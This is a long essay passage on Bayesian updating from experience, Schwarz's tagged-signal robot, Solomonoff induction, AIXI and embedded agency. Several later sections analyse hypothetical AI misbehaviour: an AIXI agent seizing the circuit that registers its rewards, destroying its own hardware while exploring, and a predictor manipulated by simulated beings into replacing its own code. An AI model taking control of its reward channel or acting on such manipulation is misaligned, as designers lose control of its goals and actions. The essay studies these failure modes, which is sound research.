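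Daniel Garber replied in 1980 with the case of someone who looks again from the same chair in the same light. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 for each look raises the probability of green from 60% to 84% after the second look and 95% after the third. After ten looks, the odds are about 118,000 to 1. But the second look repeats the first and provides hardly any new information, so the probability should stay at about 60%. A second look from a different angle might deserve much more weight, even if equally unclear.

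Carl Wagner defended the use of odds by saying that we learn nothing from a repeated glance, so its factor is 1. That gives the right result, but it makes the factor depend on more than the experience, because the same glance multiplies the odds by 3.5 the first time and by 1 the second.

The guest's current probabilities about the cloth don't determine how much a glimpse should change them either. Suppose two guests are both 60% sure that the cloth is green, one because of an earlier glimpse and the other because of the host's vague recollection. If both now have a glimpse identical to that earlier one, the first should stay at about 60% and the second should move to about 84%. Remembering the earlier glimpse would help only if the memory included enough detail about what it was like to recognise the new one as the same. Jeffrey wanted to do without propositions that describe experiences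 in that way.

James Hawthorne avoided the problem in 2004 by making the inputs to Jeffrey's rule depend on earlier experiences as well as the present one. Schwarz finds this unattractive because a reasoner's current beliefs would no longer be enough to determine how the next experience should change them. This is hardly a drawback for a machine that already stores its entire input history.

### Dependence on background beliefs

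Garber's example depends on what the guest has already seen. In 1992 David Christensen argued more generally that what an experience supports depends on the reasoner's other beliefs, and that this is a problem for Bayesian rules of updating. Jonathan Weisberg sharpened the problem in 2009 by considering later information that undermines the experience.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bulb in the dim room has a green tint, and the guest sees no connection between the bulb and the colour of the cloth. The glimpse raises the probability of green from 30% to 60%. If the guest applies Jeffrey's rule to the two colours, the probability of a tinted bulb stays at 10% whether the cloth is green or blue, so the bulb and the cloth remain independent. When the host later mentions that the bulb is tinted, the probability of green therefore stays at 60%, but it should fall back to 30% because any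 cloth would have looked greenish in that light.

Wagner (2011) replied in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that this argument applies Jeffrey's rule to the wrong list of claims. The glimpse changes the relation between the cloth and the bulb, so a list of colours alone does not meet the rule's condition. To see how a better list works, suppose that under a plain bulb a green cloth has a 70% chance of looking greenish and a blue cloth has a 20% chance, and that under a tinted bulb both have a 70% chance. Bayes' rule then gives the last column.

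| Cloth and bulb | Before the glimpse | Chance of a greenish look | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, plain | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.491 |
| Blue, plain | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.327 |
| Green, tinted | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.055 |
| Blue, tinted | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.127 |

If the guest learns that the bulb is tinted, the probability of green becomes 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.127), or 30%. If the guest learns that the bulb is plain, the probability of green becomes 60%. The glimpse has also raised the probability of a tinted bulb from 10% to 18%.

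Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, likewise denies that Weisberg found a fault in Jeffrey's rule. That seems right as a claim about the rule's mathematics. But the four new probabilities in the table came from the column of chances, which Jeffrey's rule does not supply.

Other philosophers have accepted the problem and changed the rule. Gallow proposed a method of updating on evidence that depends on the reasoner's theories. It reduces to ordinary conditionalization when the evidence does not depend on them. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek defends a different rule, in which background beliefs affect how an experience changes a reasoner's beliefs and later learning can undercut that change. He argues that this rule promotes accuracy.

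### Schwarz's robot

Schwarz approaches the input problem by asking how to design a robot that searches for mushrooms. The robot has a database of probabilities and a grid of light receptors. Different scenes can produce the same signal from the receptors. For example, a small cube nearby can look just like a larger cube further away, and a white cube under red light can look like a red cube under white light. The database therefore has to spread probability over several possible scenes.

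His first design stores a fixed set of probabilities for each signal, based on how often each scene is present when the signal occurs. Suppose earlier images have given the robot a probability of 0.8 that the pale object ahead is a mushroom and 0.2 that it is a tennis ball. At dusk it receives a blurred image that either object is equally likely to produce. Mushrooms and balls are present equally often when this image occurs, so its stored probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the robot replaces its 0.8 with 0.5. It loses what it learned from the earlier images, even though the blurred image carries no information about which object is ahead.

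The second design stores the probability of each signal given each scene, which engineers call a sensor model, and leaves the rest to Bayes' rule. If the blurred image has a probability of 0.1 with either object,

P_new(mushroom) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.8

The robot keeps its earlier knowledge. If the image had been three times as likely with a ball as with a mushroom, the probability of a mushroom would have fallen to 0.57.

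However, with a fixed sensor model, the robot cannot learn that mud on the lens has changed what its images mean. If it treats each repeated image as new evidence, it also becomes more confident with each one for no good reason, as the guest did in Garber's example.

In Schwarz's final design, the robot also assigns probabilities to the signals themselves. It can then have a probability for "the object is a mushroom and signal S arrives", and the sensor model becomes a set of conditional probabilities that experience can revise like any others. When S arrives, the robot conditionalizes on it, so the new probability of any claim A is P_old(A | S). The robot becomes certain that S arrived but remains unsure whether the object is a mushroom.

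Schwarz proposes giving each signal an arbitrary tag, so that a mushroom-hunting robot doesn't need beliefs about electrical events in its own receptors. If the robot's database is a list of English sentences, each with a probability, the engineers add entries called "A", "B", "C" and so on, and arrange for a particular signal to make entry "B" certain. The tag doesn't have to describe the signal or how anything looks. If the engineers later install receptors with different electrical outputs, they can connect the new signals to the old tags and may not need to change the database.

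Schwarz shows how this handles the second look at the tablecloth. The robot starts with a probability of 1/3 each for red, green and blue. The first tag has a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. After the tag arrives, the probability of green is 1/2, and red and blue are 1/4 each. The robot expects a second look from the same place to give the same tag. If it gives this a probability of 99% whatever the colour, the second tag doesn't change its beliefs. A robot that treated the two looks as unrelated would have used 1/4 and 1/8 again and raised the probability of green to 2/3.

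The tags also need times. A robot rolling towards a wall might receive a signal indicating a distance of five metres and then one indicating four. Without times, it might wrongly conclude that the wall is at both distances or that the first signal was faulty. Schwarz therefore has the robot become certain that a tag is present now and, a moment later, that the tag was present one step ago.

This answers Carnap's question, because the new probability of each claim Eᵢ about the world is P_old(Eᵢ | tag). Considered alone, the robot's beliefs about the world usually change as Jeffrey's rule requires. The two guests who were both 60% sure of green needed different inputs because they had different expectations about what they would experience next, which probabilities about the cloth alone don't include.

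### Treating the input bits as certain

Schwarz notes that his model closely resembles standard practice in AI. Solomonoff induction has the same structure, with the input bits as tags. The predictor becomes certain of each bit as it arrives, and every program in the mixture has to generate the bits themselves. A program can therefore explain the data partly by a dirty lens or a tinted bulb.

Suppose an alternator's digits reach the predictor through a faulty cable that flips one digit in 100. The plain alternator program is ruled out at the first flipped digit. A somewhat longer program that alternates and allows for this rate of errors loses about 81 bits of weight over 1,000 digits, compared with 1,000 for the coin-flipper, so it soon holds most of the weight in the mixture. The predictor is certain which digits it received but allows that any of them may differ from what the alternator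 printed. Because the ideal predictor also uses its entire history, programs that represent a still scene will lead it to expect a second image like the first, so the repetition will hardly change their weights.

An AI's input channel is very much like a telegraph line, and its designers decide what counts as a message. The objection that experience never makes a proposition certain therefore does not rule out the design, even if Jeffrey is right that human senses are not like telegraph lines.

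The way observations are encoded affects how much an agent has to learn for itself and what information it can use. The Pac-Man agent MC-AIXI-CTW received bits indicating whether it could smell food or see a ghost, so its designers had picked out a few useful features of the game before it began learning. A robot that receives raw brightness values has to discover such features itself. If the camera rounds two different brightnesses to the same value, no method of updating can recover the difference from that image.

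A practical robot may also be unable to update on raw signals, because conditionalizing a large set of probabilities often takes too much computation. Schwarz suggests that brains may reduce this computation by having a sensory system pick the most probable interpretation of a signal and pass only that on as input to later reasoning. This could explain why the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

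A robot could use an image classifier in the same way, but it would have to treat the classifier's label as another tag. Suppose the classifier outputs "mushroom" for 90% of mushrooms and 5% of other objects, and only 1% of the objects in a field are mushrooms. A robot that conditionalizes on this label assigns a probability of about 15% to the object being a mushroom. If its designers instead let it conditionalize on "there is a mushroom", it becomes certain that there is one, which is the original problem with the rain.

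The tags do not explain why a particular signal should support one claim about the world and not another. If a robot starts with strange enough probabilities, a lifetime of conditionalizing could lead it to treat the sight of red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue. Schwarz thinks there must be limits on reasonable starting probabilities beyond consistency, but he leaves their source open. They might be basic norms of rationality. They might follow from what beliefs are, if a brain state counts as a belief about red things partly because red things normally cause it. Or they might depend on the robot's surroundings, so that a signal supports a claim to the degree that the two actually go together there.

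Engineers could apply the last of these ideas by showing the robot thousands of objects that people have identified. This would give it good conditional probabilities, but they would depend on human perception.

Solomonoff's universal prior is another possible source. Its regret bound gives some protection, because a program that encodes a wrong interpretation of the litmus paper may also predict later instrument readings badly and so lose weight. The bound doesn't help if the error never affects a later bit. To extract a claim about paper from a program that prints bits, a designer also needs a bridge hypothesis, a belief about how states of the modelled world produce the inputs.

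### Perceptions that are not strings of symbols

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* how the theory is supposed to work for humans. It applies to strings of symbols, but human perceptions seem to consist of qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as seeing red.

One commenter answered that bits can always represent inputs, so qualia are irrelevant. Another replied that if brains compute with continuous quantities, a string of bits might only approximate human reasoning. The first commenter said that digital systems can approximate continuous ones as closely as anyone likes. The second agreed that this was true for engineering, where they had never needed more than 12 bits of precision, but pointed out that the question was about people.

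Both were right about different things. For an AI with a digital camera, the designers settled the question when they built the camera. It remains open for anyone who claims that Solomonoff induction is also the standard of good reasoning for humans. Schwarz's tags remove part of the difficulty, because in his model a tag need not describe the experience that produces it. Two inputs need different tags only if the difference between them should affect what the reasoner believes.

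Schwarz also suggests that tags could explain why qualia seem so mysterious. To his robot, tags and facts about the world look like the same kind of thing. The robot could know every physical fact about a scene and its own receptors and still be unsure which tag the scene would give it, because its database contains no logical connection between those facts and the tag. It might conclude that physics leaves out some special kind of fact, even though the robot is entirely physical. If human minds work similarly, bits could carry any information that qualia give people. Schwarz offers this as a possibility, and says he isn't using the model to make direct claims about consciousness.

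### Sellars on the given

In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that experience gives people knowledge that rests on no other knowledge and supports everything else they know. He called this idea the myth of the given. If an experience is a bare sensation, it contains no claim, so it is hard to see how it could be a reason for a belief. If it contains a claim, such as "this looks green", the person needs concepts and background knowledge to have it, so it cannot be the foundation of all knowledge.

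Sellars illustrated this with an assistant in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. A tie that seems green in the shop turns out to be blue in daylight, and the assistant learns to say indoors that the tie "looks green". To use this phrase properly, he must already know what it is for a tie to be green and which conditions are good for judging colours. His cautious report about how the tie looks therefore depends on knowledge about the world, whereas empiricists had assumed that knowledge about the world depends on such reports.

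Schwarz accepts much of this criticism, and his model is designed to avoid it. When a tag arrives, the robot's probabilities change without it inferring that there is a mushroom from a premise about its sensations, and it needs no words or concepts for the tag. The conditional probabilities that link tags to scenes contain the background knowledge that Sellars demanded. The robot can revise these links as it learns about lighting or the state of its lens, and it doesn't have to treat any ordinary claim about the world as beyond doubt.

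This answers the engineering question, but Sellars wanted to know what entitles someone to a belief. He held that to know a tie is green, a person must be able to recognise that their own report is a reliable sign of green things. A thermostat also changes state when its sensor does, but nobody thinks it has reasons for doing so. A Bayesian can reply that a robot comes much closer to Sellars's standard if it has beliefs about how reliable its camera is, because it can then test the camera and discount a faulty image. But the robot's confidence in those tests depends on other probabilities, and eventually on ones it had before it received any evidence.

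### Haack on warrant

The British philosopher Susan Haack objects to the use of probability itself. In her view, a person's sensory experience helps justify a belief by being, along with their other beliefs, part of what causes and sustains it. She compares this to a crossword, with experiences as the clues and other beliefs as the entries already filled in. How reasonable an entry is depends on how well it fits the clue and the crossing entries, how reasonable those entries are on other grounds, and how much of the puzzle is complete.

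Haack calls the resulting quality of a belief its warrant, and argues that degrees of warrant do not behave like probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, but if there is no evidence either way, neither has any warrant. The probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either one, but two pieces of evidence together can give a claim more warrant than either would alone. Because warrant has several components, it may also be impossible to rank two beliefs by warrant.

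A Bayesian can accept the crossword comparison, since the bulb and tablecloth examples already show how the effect of an experience can depend on another belief, and how the experience can change that belief in return. On whether the formalism leaves out experience itself, Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, defends a version of Bayesianism in which an experience counts as evidence simply because it gives someone a reason to believe something. On this view, a Bayesian can't dismiss an experience merely because it isn't an argument or a measurement. But the view doesn't determine how much the experience should count, and Dormandy acknowledges that the Bayesian framework by itself doesn't specify what evidence is.

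Haack's point about combined evidence is the easiest to answer. The rule about two claims gives the chance that both are true, but combined evidence changes the probability of a single claim. If a claim starts at 50% and two independent witnesses each multiply its odds by 4, its probability rises to 80% after the first witness and 94% after the second.

Her point about missing evidence is more serious, because a probability of 50% can come from complete ignorance or from extensive testing. One reply is that new data affects the probability differently in the two cases. Under Laplace's rule, someone who has seen no tosses of a coin gives heads 50%, and moves to 67% after a single head. Someone who has seen 500 heads and 500 tails also gives heads 50%, but moves only to 50.05%. The person's full set of probabilities therefore reflects the difference Haack describes, even though the probability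 of heads on the next toss does not.

Jeffrey's own view allows a more direct reply, because he represented a state of belief by a set of probability functions instead of just one. For a claim with no evidence either way, the functions in the set could give it every value from 0 to 1, so neither the claim nor its negation would have any guaranteed support. The set would narrow as evidence came in. This is much closer to Haack's notion of warrant, and it fits her view that some pairs of claims should have no definite order.

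Using such sets would create serious problems for designers of an approximation to Solomonoff induction. They could start with the universal priors of many reference machines, but the priors of two such machines gave probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 that the next digit after 0101010101 would be a 1. With both priors in its set, the AI could conclude almost nothing about that digit. Schwarz notes that standard ways of approximating an update, such as random sampling, do not extend easily to sets of probabilities. The AI would also need a new rule for choosing an action whenever the best action differed between members of the set.

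Haack still seems right that a probability doesn't show whether an agent has good grounds for it. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI is 99% sure that leaving its prescribed course means losing all future reward, although it has never tried doing so. Another agent might be 99% sure of the same thing after hundreds of experiments. Someone who could inspect both agents' priors would see that only the second agent's confidence came from evidence. But both priors satisfy the rules of probability, so a designer needs some other reason to reject the dogmatic one.

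## From predicted inputs to a description of the world

In Solomonoff induction, a program gains weight only by printing the agent's inputs. The laws of physics, however short, do not print camera images, so they can enter the mixture only together with code that finds the camera in the simulated universe and turns its state into bits. That code expresses a bridge hypothesis. If the laws take 1,000 bits and the camera code takes 5,000, the combined program's weight is 2^(−6,000).

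In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out that when physicists apply Occam's razor, they favor theories with simple equations and don't count the very complex translation from quantum fields to pixels. A predictor of inputs has to count both the equations and the translation.

### Cai's world

Bensinger's essay series *Naturalized Induction* (2020), developed from Yudkowsky's ideas, illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent called Cai. At each step Cai receives four colours and must predict the next four. It assumes that it is the black centre tile of a 3 × 3 grid of white, grey and black tiles, and that the four colours are those of the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It also assumes that each tile changes by fixed laws that depend only on the tiles directly beside, above and below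 it.

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its laws are more complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between another white tile and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the law about swapping shades. Its bridge is the same as A's, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

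| Step | Colours (south, west, north, east) | Top row of the grid under A | Top row of the grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | white, white, white | white, white, white |
| 2 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | white, white, grey | white, white, grey |
| 3 | cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | white, black, white | white, grey, white |
| 4 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | white, white, grey | grey, white, grey |

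Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but at step 3 the tile north of Cai is black under A and grey under B, and Cai can learn about that tile only through the colours. The next input will distinguish the hypotheses, because A predicts yellow in the west and B predicts magenta. Until then, the choice depends on the prior. Suppose A needs 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while B needs 20 for its laws and 18 for its bridge. B's total is 12 bits shorter, so it has 4,096 times A's weight.

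Bensinger describes two ways the balance between laws and bridge can go wrong. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, an agent could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, the agent must conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations. Solomonoff's prior gives some protection against the first error because all those rules make the program long. But it counts only the total length, so it penalizes a bit of physics and a bit of bridge equally. A program also has no marker showing where its laws end and its bridge begins.

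In Kosoy's example of how this goes wrong, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes. This is absurd as physics, because the laws would have to depend on one particular camera, but a program that predicts inputs needs very little code to check whether all pixels are black. If that code takes ten bits, the hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. Evidence gathered while the camera is covered could reduce that weight further, but it is far larger than any physicist would allow.

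### The charge of dualism

Bensinger calls a reasoner Cartesian, after Descartes's division between mind and matter, if it assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept this description of AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player.

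Bensinger argues that this boundary would cause AIXI to make serious mistakes. If its designers reward exploration and let it choose its own experiments, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. It would evaluate this action by comparing the inputs that various programs predict after the impact, without considering that it might no longer exist to receive them. A program that stops when the anvil lands needs extra code to do so, and AIXI has no experience of stopping that could favour such a program.

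Damage and upgrades raise the same difficulty. With a mirror and enough time, AIXI could learn a lot about the machine in the room, including that an anvil would crush it. But Bensinger thinks AIXI still wouldn't recognize that its own reasoning depends on the machine's physical state, so it wouldn't see why a faster processor would help it think.

He also expects AIXI to take control of the circuit that registers its rewards, once it learns that the circuit's state predicts reward better than anything else does. This would defeat the designers' purpose, but it wouldn't be a mistake about the world, because AIXI tries to maximise only the reward signal.

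### What AIXI's defenders reply

Bensinger's claim that AIXI can't consider its own death is too strong. One of three anonymous AIXI specialists who commented on his essays saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" or "nothing" forever, with the worst possible reward or a neutral one. AIXI already considers programs that print such endings. The formalism can also represent a sequence that stops. Wyeth and Hutter interpret the probability lost to stalled programs as the chance that the interaction ends.

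Other commenters argued that a bridge hypothesis would emerge by itself inside the winning program. One imagined AIXI finding a function S that gives the state of the universe at each time t, and a function f that locates AIXI's machine in that state and reads off its input bits. AIXI would then predict the input f(S(t)), and f would be its bridge hypothesis, learned in the same way as everything else. Another expected an AIXI running on a laptop to notice the laptop, tamper with it a little and discover that this changes what it experiences.

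The commenter who proposed f also pointed out that f has no defined value once the machine no longer exists. AIXI would then have to switch to some other model of its inputs, and the result would be hard to predict.

Both sides can accept that AIXI would learn the physics of anvils. They disagree about what it would expect after an event unlike anything in its data. Suppose three programs have matched every input so far. After the impact, the shortest program outputs ordinary images, a second, two bits longer, outputs black images with a neutral reward, and a third, four bits longer than the shortest, outputs black images with the worst reward. Their weights are in the ratio 16:4:1, so AIXI gives ordinary images a probability of 76%. A different reference machine could reverse the order of the programs' lengths, and no input before the impact would change the odds.

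A human engineer who has seen other computers smashed concludes that AIXI's computer would stop working too if it were smashed. AIXI can also watch computers being smashed, but it learns from this only how they look through its camera. To apply the lesson to itself, it needs a program that derives its inputs from the state of its own hardware. Minor damage could favor such a program. If a scratch on the lens has blurred the images just as optics predicts, a program that simulates the lens gains weight over one that does not, and it also makes predictions about heavier blows. The commenters are right that experience can teach AIXI a lot about its own body. Bensinger's objection remains strong for the first fatal accident, because AIXI can't learn from it.

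Another comment points out that a program simulating a world that includes AIXI's machine can work out the machine's actions without reading them from AIXI. Its predictions are then the same whatever AIXI does, so all actions have equal value in that world, and that world has no effect on AIXI's choice. A complete description of the world would therefore not help AIXI choose actions.

### Predictors missing from their own hypotheses

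For exact AIXI, such a program can't exist. AIXI's mixture contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the theorem that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth requires its mixture to give some weight to the true world, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Without it, the predictions may never converge.

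A computable agent can have a similar problem. AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits, and its own program is longer than that, so it never considers itself. A program can still contain its own complete source code, through a technique called quining, as a commenter on Bensinger's essays noted. Another commenter replied that the source code leaves out the contents of memory and the voltages in the circuits. An agent that fully simulated itself before every action would also never act, because the simulated agent would have to simulate itself as well.

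Adding the missing hypotheses one at a time doesn't work when two agents model each other. Suppose the first agent adds the second agent's program to its mixture. This changes the first agent's predictions and may change its actions, so the second agent's model of it may be out of date. Correcting that model can change the second agent's behaviour, which may make the first agent's new hypothesis wrong. The designers need a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it.

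Predictions can still be useful without a grain of truth. The regret bound still holds, so a passive predictor does almost as well as any program could. If it can't compute another agent's behaviour, it can treat that behaviour as partly random. But it is no longer guaranteed to eventually find the true probabilities.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent as one of its computations, and uses that environment as the reference machine. This is a principled way to choose the machine, but designers could apply it to a real robot only if they already knew what sort of computer the physical world resembles.

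### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to include AIXI in its own model is to have the universal prior predict the agent's actions and inputs as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Programs gain weight when they have predicted the agent's past actions well, so the agent's behaviour becomes evidence about its world.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea mathematically on a very simple world, in which each input is a copy of the action the agent has just taken. A short program describes this world. If that program is 20 bits long, ordinary AIXI's mixture gives the correct series of inputs a probability of at least about one in a million, however long the series gets. They show that, for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the correct inputs falls towards zero, so it never fully learns that the inputs are copies.

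If the designers rescale the predictions so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictions do converge to the truth, in this world and in every deterministic one. The failure therefore comes from probability lost to programs that match the history so far and then stall, not from probability given to the wrong digit. Nobody knows whether rescaling also works in random worlds. The harmful sequences of actions are uncomputable worst cases, and joint AIXI might never choose one. The result shows that a guarantee fails, but provides little evidence about how the agent would behave.

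*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes an agent that predicts its actions and inputs together, but enlarges the class of hypotheses to include the agent itself. Each hypothesis, called a universe, is a program that generates both the agent's actions and its inputs. These programs can use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, to check whether the agent's own mixture gives a particular next digit a probability above some threshold.

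This definition is circular because the mixture averages over programs that consult the oracle, and the oracle answers questions about the mixture. The paper proves that an oracle with consistent answers exists. Such an oracle can avoid apparent paradoxes by answering at random. In an example from earlier work on these oracles, a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine's own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed yes would be false because the machine would never print 1, and a fixed no would be false because it would always print 1. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, which removes the contradiction.

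With this oracle, the agent's predictions converge to the truth in every universe in the class, including universes that contain other agents of the same kind. The agent also has reason to expect some of them to resemble it. Two unrelated 1,000-bit agents take 2,000 bits to describe, but an agent of that size and its copy take only slightly more than 1,000. The agent can therefore treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

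With this oracle, a program has to fix a limit on its questions before it prints each digit, so agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. All the agents must also share the same oracle and prior. An older design, the reflective oracle, allows unlimited planning and different priors, but it arbitrarily divides the probability of stalled programs between the digits 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles an excellent approach, partly because some of these oracles are limit-computable, but they regard its need for unlimited computation as a serious limitation.

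*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that its agents are uncomputable, that a neural network built to imitate them would probably lose the grain of truth, and that nobody knows how much this would reduce accuracy. It leaves open how an agent could safely change its own program. Counting actions as evidence can also make a dogmatic prior worse, because the agent may believe that merely departing from its usual behaviour is a sign that it lives in a world with little reward.

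The theory removes the boundary between the agent's actions and the rest of the world, but it does not link the agent's inputs to a description of that world. Its universes are probability distributions over actions and inputs, with no separate account of what produces them. Cai could use it to predict its own behaviour perfectly and still not know whether the tile to its north is black or grey.

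### Searching the world for the agent

Another approach describes the world without reference to the agent's inputs and then looks for the agent in it. In an early version, suggested by a commenter on Bensinger's essays, the agent has a description of its own program and tries to prove statements of the form "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world goes like that". In doing so, it would discover which transistors in the world carry out its computations. Yudkowsky replied that this plausibly answered one part of the problem. The suggestion left open which prior over universes to use and exactly how to identify computations equivalent to the agent's own.

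Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a formal theory along these lines, called infra-Bayesian physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use one, and judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might give a rule for every second digit in a sequence and no probabilities for the others. Kosoy notes that an ordinary Bayesian may fail to learn this rule if all its hypotheses are wrong about the other digits.

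Each hypothesis in the theory covers both the physical world and the results of computations. For example, a hypothesis might include the claim that the number on a certain screen equals the output of a certain program. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the world is running. It compares how the world would look if a program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If the two worlds are completely different, the program is running. If they are identical, the agent has no reason to think the program is running, and a partial overlap gives a probability in between.

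The agent applies this test to its own program. Suppose physical events in a hypothetical world depend on which hand the agent's program would raise on seeing a red room. That world must be running the program with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent may see a red room. This general rule replaces all the special code for finding a particular camera. A hypothesis can consist of the laws of physics, and it is not penalized for the complexity of the agent's eyes.

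Under this solution, the agent can never be sure that a program is *not* running, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal it. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it cannot act on a wish that some program should not run, and can only want more programs to run. This restriction is called the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy calls it the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. For example, the agent could not simply object to a program that amounts to a person suffering. It also does not distinguish a thing from a simulation of it, and gives no weight to how many copies of itself exist.

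Kosoy told Filan that the original article contained no proven bounds on loss, though she thought its ideas would support some very simple ones. The computation such an agent needs depends on its prior, as it does for ordinary Bayesian agents. So physicalism offers the clearest account of what it would mean for an AI to model the world itself, but it lacks a guarantee comparable to the regret bound and limits what the AI can care about.

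### Worlds built to mislead the predictor

Kosoy credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an argument, based on the length of bridge hypotheses, that the inhabitants of other possible worlds could manipulate the universal prior. Suppose one of the programs in the mixture simulates a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve there. They work out that an AI in our world uses Solomonoff induction and want to influence it. They simulate the AI's inputs and write them somewhere that takes very little code to find, such as the spins of certain electrons. The program that simulates their universe and reads those spins now predicts our AI's camera images, with a much shorter bridge than the one from our physics to the camera.

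If this saves 100 bits in total, the AI considers the simulated universe 2^100 times as likely as the ordinary one. The beings can print accurate inputs for years and then insert a false prediction when they choose.

The main reply is that the beings' program drops out of the mixture once the real input contradicts its prediction, and the regret bound limits the total loss from all such programs. Kosoy accepts this but doubts that it is enough. The beings might predict a disaster unless the AI immediately replaces itself with code they have chosen, and by the time the prediction fails, the original AI no longer exists. An AI that selects actions is even more vulnerable, because the beings can threaten terrible results for an action, as in a dogmatic prior, and the AI then never tests the threat by taking that action. Kosoy's remedy is physicalism, which removes the beings' advantage by removing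 the penalty on our own world's bridge. She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same world would come to agree on whether they live in a simulation, but has not proved it.

The argument depends on comparing program lengths, which nobody has done. The beings' program has to include their laws and whatever picks out their message, and the 100 bits are only an illustration. A predictor we could build would also be hard to attack like this, because it has to stop programs after a limited time, and simulating a civilisation that simulates our world would take an enormous number of steps. The argument is more damaging to the claim that the exact universal prior is an ideal of good reasoning. If the comparison does favour the beings, unlimited computing power would make the predictor's picture of the world less accurate.

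### Would the best predictor have the truest picture?

There is a good case that predicting inputs well requires knowing a lot about the world. Suppose the true laws need a bridge of a million bits, and predict each camera image one bit better than a crude rule of thumb. At 60 images a second, that advantage offsets the length of the bridge in less than five hours. Years of varied data would therefore strongly favour programs that contain accurate models of lenses, light and the objects in front of the camera.

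This also answers part of Kosoy's complaint that a Cartesian agent cannot reason about cosmology or evolution, which concern times before the agent existed. If simulating the distant past is the shortest way to predict what fossils look like, the program that Solomonoff induction favors will simulate it.

The case is weaker for anything that doesn't affect the inputs. One program might simulate galaxies whose light will never reach the camera, while another deletes them once they are out of range, and both would print the same bits forever. Deleting the galaxies probably takes extra code, so the second program gets less weight. That seems right, but it comes only from the prior, because the data fit both programs equally well. In the argument about manipulated priors, the same preference for short programs leads to a false picture that also fits every input so far.

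Even when the winning program contains a true description of the world, someone has to find it in the code. Two programs with the same total length can divide that length differently between laws and bridge, as Cai's hypotheses do, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either division. If A and B had always predicted the same colours, Cai could have predicted every colour, but its opinion about the northern tile would have depended on the programming language used to measure the two hypotheses.

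## Where hypotheses and logical knowledge come from

Cai had only two hypotheses to compare, and Bensinger wrote both. Bayes' rule can reweigh the hypotheses on a list but can't add new ones. The ideal predictor avoids this limit because it starts with every program. A real machine, however, needs a source of good hypotheses, and Solomonoff's theory gives no efficient method for finding them.

A hundred bits of data can be enough to single out one 100-bit program, but the computation needed to find it still grows exponentially with the program's length, as in Levin search.

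### Theories as guesses

Critical rationalists think this gap is fatal to the approach. Popper held that scientists invent theories to explain something puzzling, then use observations to criticise them. They do not derive theories from data. A table of planetary positions, for example, does not contain the idea that mass curves spacetime. On this view, a method that begins with observations and a fixed list of hypotheses leaves out the invention of theories, the step in which knowledge grows. Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, a prominent advocate of his philosophy, also reject induction, so they deny that evidence can make a theory probable.

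Solomonoff induction is closer to Popper's picture than this objection suggests. It makes all its guesses before the first observation instead of deriving programs from data, and the data then rule out the programs that predict wrongly. The objection therefore doesn't affect the ideal's guarantee, but it is serious for a machine that can consider only a few million programs. The claim that evidence never makes a theory more probable is harder to accept. An engineer with two unrefuted theories about when a bridge will fail has to decide how much to rely on each, and the theories' records of successful predictions seem relevant.

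### Is the ideal a kind of reasoning at all?

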